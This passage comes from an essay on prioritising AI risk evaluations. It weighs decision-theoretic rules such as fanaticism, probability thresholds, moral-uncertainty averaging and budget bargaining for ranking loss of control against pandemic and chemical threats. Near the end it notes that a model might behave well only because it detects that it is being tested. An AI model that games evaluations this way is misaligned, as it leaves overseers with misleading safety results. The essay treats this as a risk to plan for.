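Without a cap, an assessor may be committed to fanaticism, the view that for any certain benefit and any tiny probability, there is some prize large enough to make the gamble better. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who must choose between two charities. One would certainly save a life by handing out bednets against malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day support infinitely many blissful minds. Even if the donation had only a 1 in 10^100 chance of making the difference, the research would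 have the higher expected value.

Finite numbers can have a similar effect. If 10^36 future lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^30 is worth as much as saving a million lives. No assessment team could tell whether its work had reduced the risk by that much or increased it.

Beckstead and Thomas show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further exchange he offers multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by 0.1% of its current value. Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

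Any theory has a wrong implication somewhere in this story. Under a "reckless" theory, it is right to trade a sure thing for almost no chance of an enormous prize. Under a "timid" theory, it is at some point right to refuse a vastly larger prize because it is very slightly less likely. The only alternative is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. An assessor who lets the weight grow with every additional future life is reckless, and one who caps it is timid.

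Timidity also has strange consequences. If total value has a limit, the loss from human extinction depends on how close the universe already is to that limit, and therefore on how many happy beings live in galaxies nobody will ever reach. Wilkinson makes the same point about the past, arguing that facts about ancient Egypt could change which gamble is better today. Wilkinson has since defended this argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against objections by the philosophers Russell and Goodsell.

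He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism must be wrong, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. But the same insensitivity makes people just as unreliable when they judge that a 1 in 10 billion risk deserves attention.

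An assessor can avoid the puzzle about Egypt by adopting a cap for a practical reason. Estimates of F and of very small probabilities are unreliable, and when they are multiplied together, the least reliable figure dominates. An assessor who adopts a cap for that reason doesn't have to claim that value itself is limited, and could raise the cap if the estimates improved. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), arguing that people can reasonably set the theory aside when values are huge and it gives bad results. That is sensible advice for someone on their deathbed, but it leaves a regulator without a method. A summary from the Global Priorities Institute describes a middle position that Tarsney calls permissivism, under which taking the long shot is allowed but not required. On that view, two assessors could rank the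 domains differently without either being irrational.

How much this matters for AI depends on the real probabilities. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, contrast buying home insurance with giving your wallet to a stranger who promises to use secret powers to grant you any reward you name. It is reasonable to buy the insurance even when the chance of a claim is well under 1%, but not to hand over the wallet. The superforecasters' estimate of about 1 in 20,000 a year for extinction from AI is much more like a risk people insure against. But a team that cut that risk by one part in a thousand would have only a 1 in 20 million chance of preventing extinction in a given year, so supporting its work is less like buying ordinary insurance than the overall risk suggests.

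### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), argue that people should treat a very small probability as zero, whatever is at stake. Suppose an assessor ignores every yearly chance below 1 in a million. The chemical attack keeps nearly all its 800 expected deaths, the pandemic falls to 720, and loss of control falls to zero. The assessor meant to stop the distant future from dominating the ranking, but has also ignored the possible deaths of 8 billion living people.

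The result also depends on how the assessor describes the danger. A 1 in 10 million chance each year is about 1 in 100,000 over a century, which is above the threshold. Loss of control would therefore count in a plan for the century but not in a plan for the year. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises this problem and adds that anyone who ignores improbable outcomes must be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Under the threshold above, an assessor would see no benefit in cutting the chance of losing control from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 2 billion.

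Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, which they call tail discounting. If the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range have a small enough combined probability, it uses them only to break ties. They still consider it an implausibly extreme form of timidity, but it suggests a simpler rule for ranking.

### A tie-breaker

The assessor could rank domains by expected deaths and compare existential probabilities only when the death tolls are similar. In the three-domain example, this puts loss of control first, the pandemic second and the chemical attack third. If the assessor then discovers the tenfold error, loss of control has 80 expected deaths and drops to last place.

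This rule is attractive because people have to agree on very little to use it. Someone who thinks losing humanity is slightly worse than its death toll would break the tie the same way as someone who accepts Sagan's weight of 62,500. Its weakness is that exact ties never occur outside hypothetical examples, so the assessor has to decide what counts as similar.

Suppose "similar" means within a factor of two, and the expected deaths are 800 for loss of control, 1,400 for the pandemic and 2,400 for the chemical attack. Loss of control ranks above the pandemic, because their tolls are similar and it is more likely to end in an existential catastrophe. The pandemic ranks above the chemical attack for the same reason. But the chemical attack ranks above loss of control, because its expected toll is three times as high, so the rule can't put the three risks in order.

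Fixed bands, such as 100 to 1,000 expected deaths and 1,000 to 10,000, would prevent circular rankings. But they would also rank a chemical attack with 1,010 expected deaths above loss of control with 990, however large the future at stake. A tie-breaker therefore works well for close cases, but it is a poor way to express a belief that the future matters a great deal.

### When nobody knows which moral view is right

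The choice of rule depends partly on moral views that philosophers still dispute. One response is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. An assessor estimates how likely each view is to be correct, multiplies that probability by how much is at stake on that view, and adds up the results. Greaves and Ord call this maximising expected moral value. They show that as the number of possible future people grows, the total view eventually largely determines the result, even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

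In their example, the present generation makes a sacrifice that lowers everyone's lifetime well-being by 0.1% and cuts the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, the future holds 10,000 more generations of the same size. On the total view, the cut in risk is worth a tenth of a generation's well-being, a hundred times the sacrifice. On a person-affecting view that leaves out future people, only the loss counts. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. Anyone who gives the total view more than about 1% of the credence they give the person-affecting view should make the sacrifice.

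The same reasoning gives an intermediate existential weight. If an assessor gives 10% credence to a view on which F is 9.99 trillion and 90% to a view on which it is zero, the average F is 999 billion and the weight is about 126. With 1% credence in the larger figure, the weight is still about 13.

This calculation assumes that both views measure well-being on the same scale and disagree only about whose well-being counts. Greaves and Ord acknowledge other ways to compare them. Some methods adjust the scales to give each view equal influence, which makes it much harder for the total view to dominate. The result also weakens under critical-level views, on which an extra life improves the world only if that life's well-being exceeds some minimum. If most future lives would fall below that minimum, counting them would favour extinction.

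Anyone who prefers a cap faces a further difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas prove that if people combine moral theories by expected utility, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes their overall preferences reckless. An assessor who is 99% sure that value has a limit must then act as if it had none whenever the stakes are large enough. This is at least as good a reason to doubt the method as to drop the cap, since the method gives most influence to whichever theory assigns the largest values. Greaves and Ord accept that the method fails for absurd views, such as the view that setting cats on fire is extremely good, but they think the total view has too much support among philosophers to count as absurd.

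### Separate budgets

An assessor could give each view a share of the budget instead of averaging them. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, describes a donor, Jane, who can't decide between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Many people think she should divide her money in proportion to her confidence in each theory. Coefficient Giving has used a similar approach, called "worldview diversification", for billions of dollars of donations.

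An assessor who was 30% confident that the lost future should dominate could spend 30% of the budget on existential outcomes and 70% on bounded ones. The existential budget would go first to loss of control. The bounded budget would go first to the chemical attack (799 expected deaths from events humanity survives) and then to the pandemic (720). An error about loss of control could waste the 30% but wouldn't affect the other 70%, and nobody would have to agree on F.

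But the same protection would keep the existential share at 30% even if new evidence raised the yearly chance of losing control from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, because the split depends on confidence in moral views and not on the size of the danger. Dividing the money also doesn't help with decisions that can't be divided, such as whether a developer releases a model or holds it back.

Kaczmarek and colleagues identify cases where splitting resources is worse than either side's preferred option. In one, flooding threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and two theories disagree about which animals matter more. Using half the bricks to block each shaft lets water into both and kills all the animals. In another case, half the money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, so the effects cancel out. Two half-funded testing programmes could fail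 like the half-blocked shafts if neither could afford enough skilled staff to find anything.

They therefore suggest that the theories should bargain, as though each had a representative who could make deals. In the fertility case, both representatives would do better by funding bednets, which both theories consider worthwhile. The shared testing project described earlier, which was 60% as effective as specialised work in each domain, could be a deal of this kind. If an assessor has two teams whose effects add up, assigning one to each domain prevents 80 expected deaths from chemical attacks and cuts the chance of losing control by one part in a thousand. Putting both on the shared project prevents 96 deaths and cuts the chance by 1.2 parts in a thousand, so both sides gain whatever weight they give to extinction.

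### From a ranking to a work plan

All of these rules except the bargain rank dangers only by how bad they are, while the bargain also compares what the work would achieve. Bostrom noted in *Existential Risks* that a risk is more serious if people's actions can make it much more or less likely. For an assessor, the relevant action is one more evaluation, and its value depends mainly on whether the result could change someone's decision.

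If a developer has already applied its strictest safeguards against biological weapons, another test confirming that a model is dangerous won't change what the developer does. The same is true of a loss-of-control test if the developer can't act on the result. A first test for chemical weapons could matter more, since nobody knows what the result will be. The table therefore multiplies each domain's yearly loss by the chance that one more evaluation changes a decision, and by the share of the loss that the new decision would remove. Both figures are hypothetical.

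| Domain | Chance of changing a decision | Share of loss removed | Yearly loss prevented, F = 40 billion | Yearly loss prevented, F = 9.99 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1% | 10% | 4.8 | 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 20% | 2.4 | 201 |
| Chemical attack | 10% | 20% | 16 | 36 |

At the smaller F, the chemical evaluation should come first, even though chemical weapons rank last by yearly loss. At the larger F, loss of control is so much worse than the other threats that the evaluation for it should come first, even though it is unlikely to change anything. Anthropic's published criteria include part of this reasoning, since they give priority to threats where early work would prepare the company for others.

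The figures should also allow for misleading results. A developer may remove a safeguard after a falsely reassuring test, or delay a useful product after a false alarm. If half the decisions changed by an evaluation were mistakes, and these did as much harm as the good ones prevented, the evaluation would have no net benefit, however serious the danger. Misleading results are a particular concern for loss of control, where a model might behave well only because it detects the test.

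The ranking also depends on what others are doing. Suppose two government institutes start testing for chemical weapons, and the chance that a third evaluation changes a decision falls from 10% to 1%. The chemical evaluation would then prevent 1.6 units of loss a year at the smaller F, and the assessor's next evaluation should be for loss of control, even though neither danger has changed.
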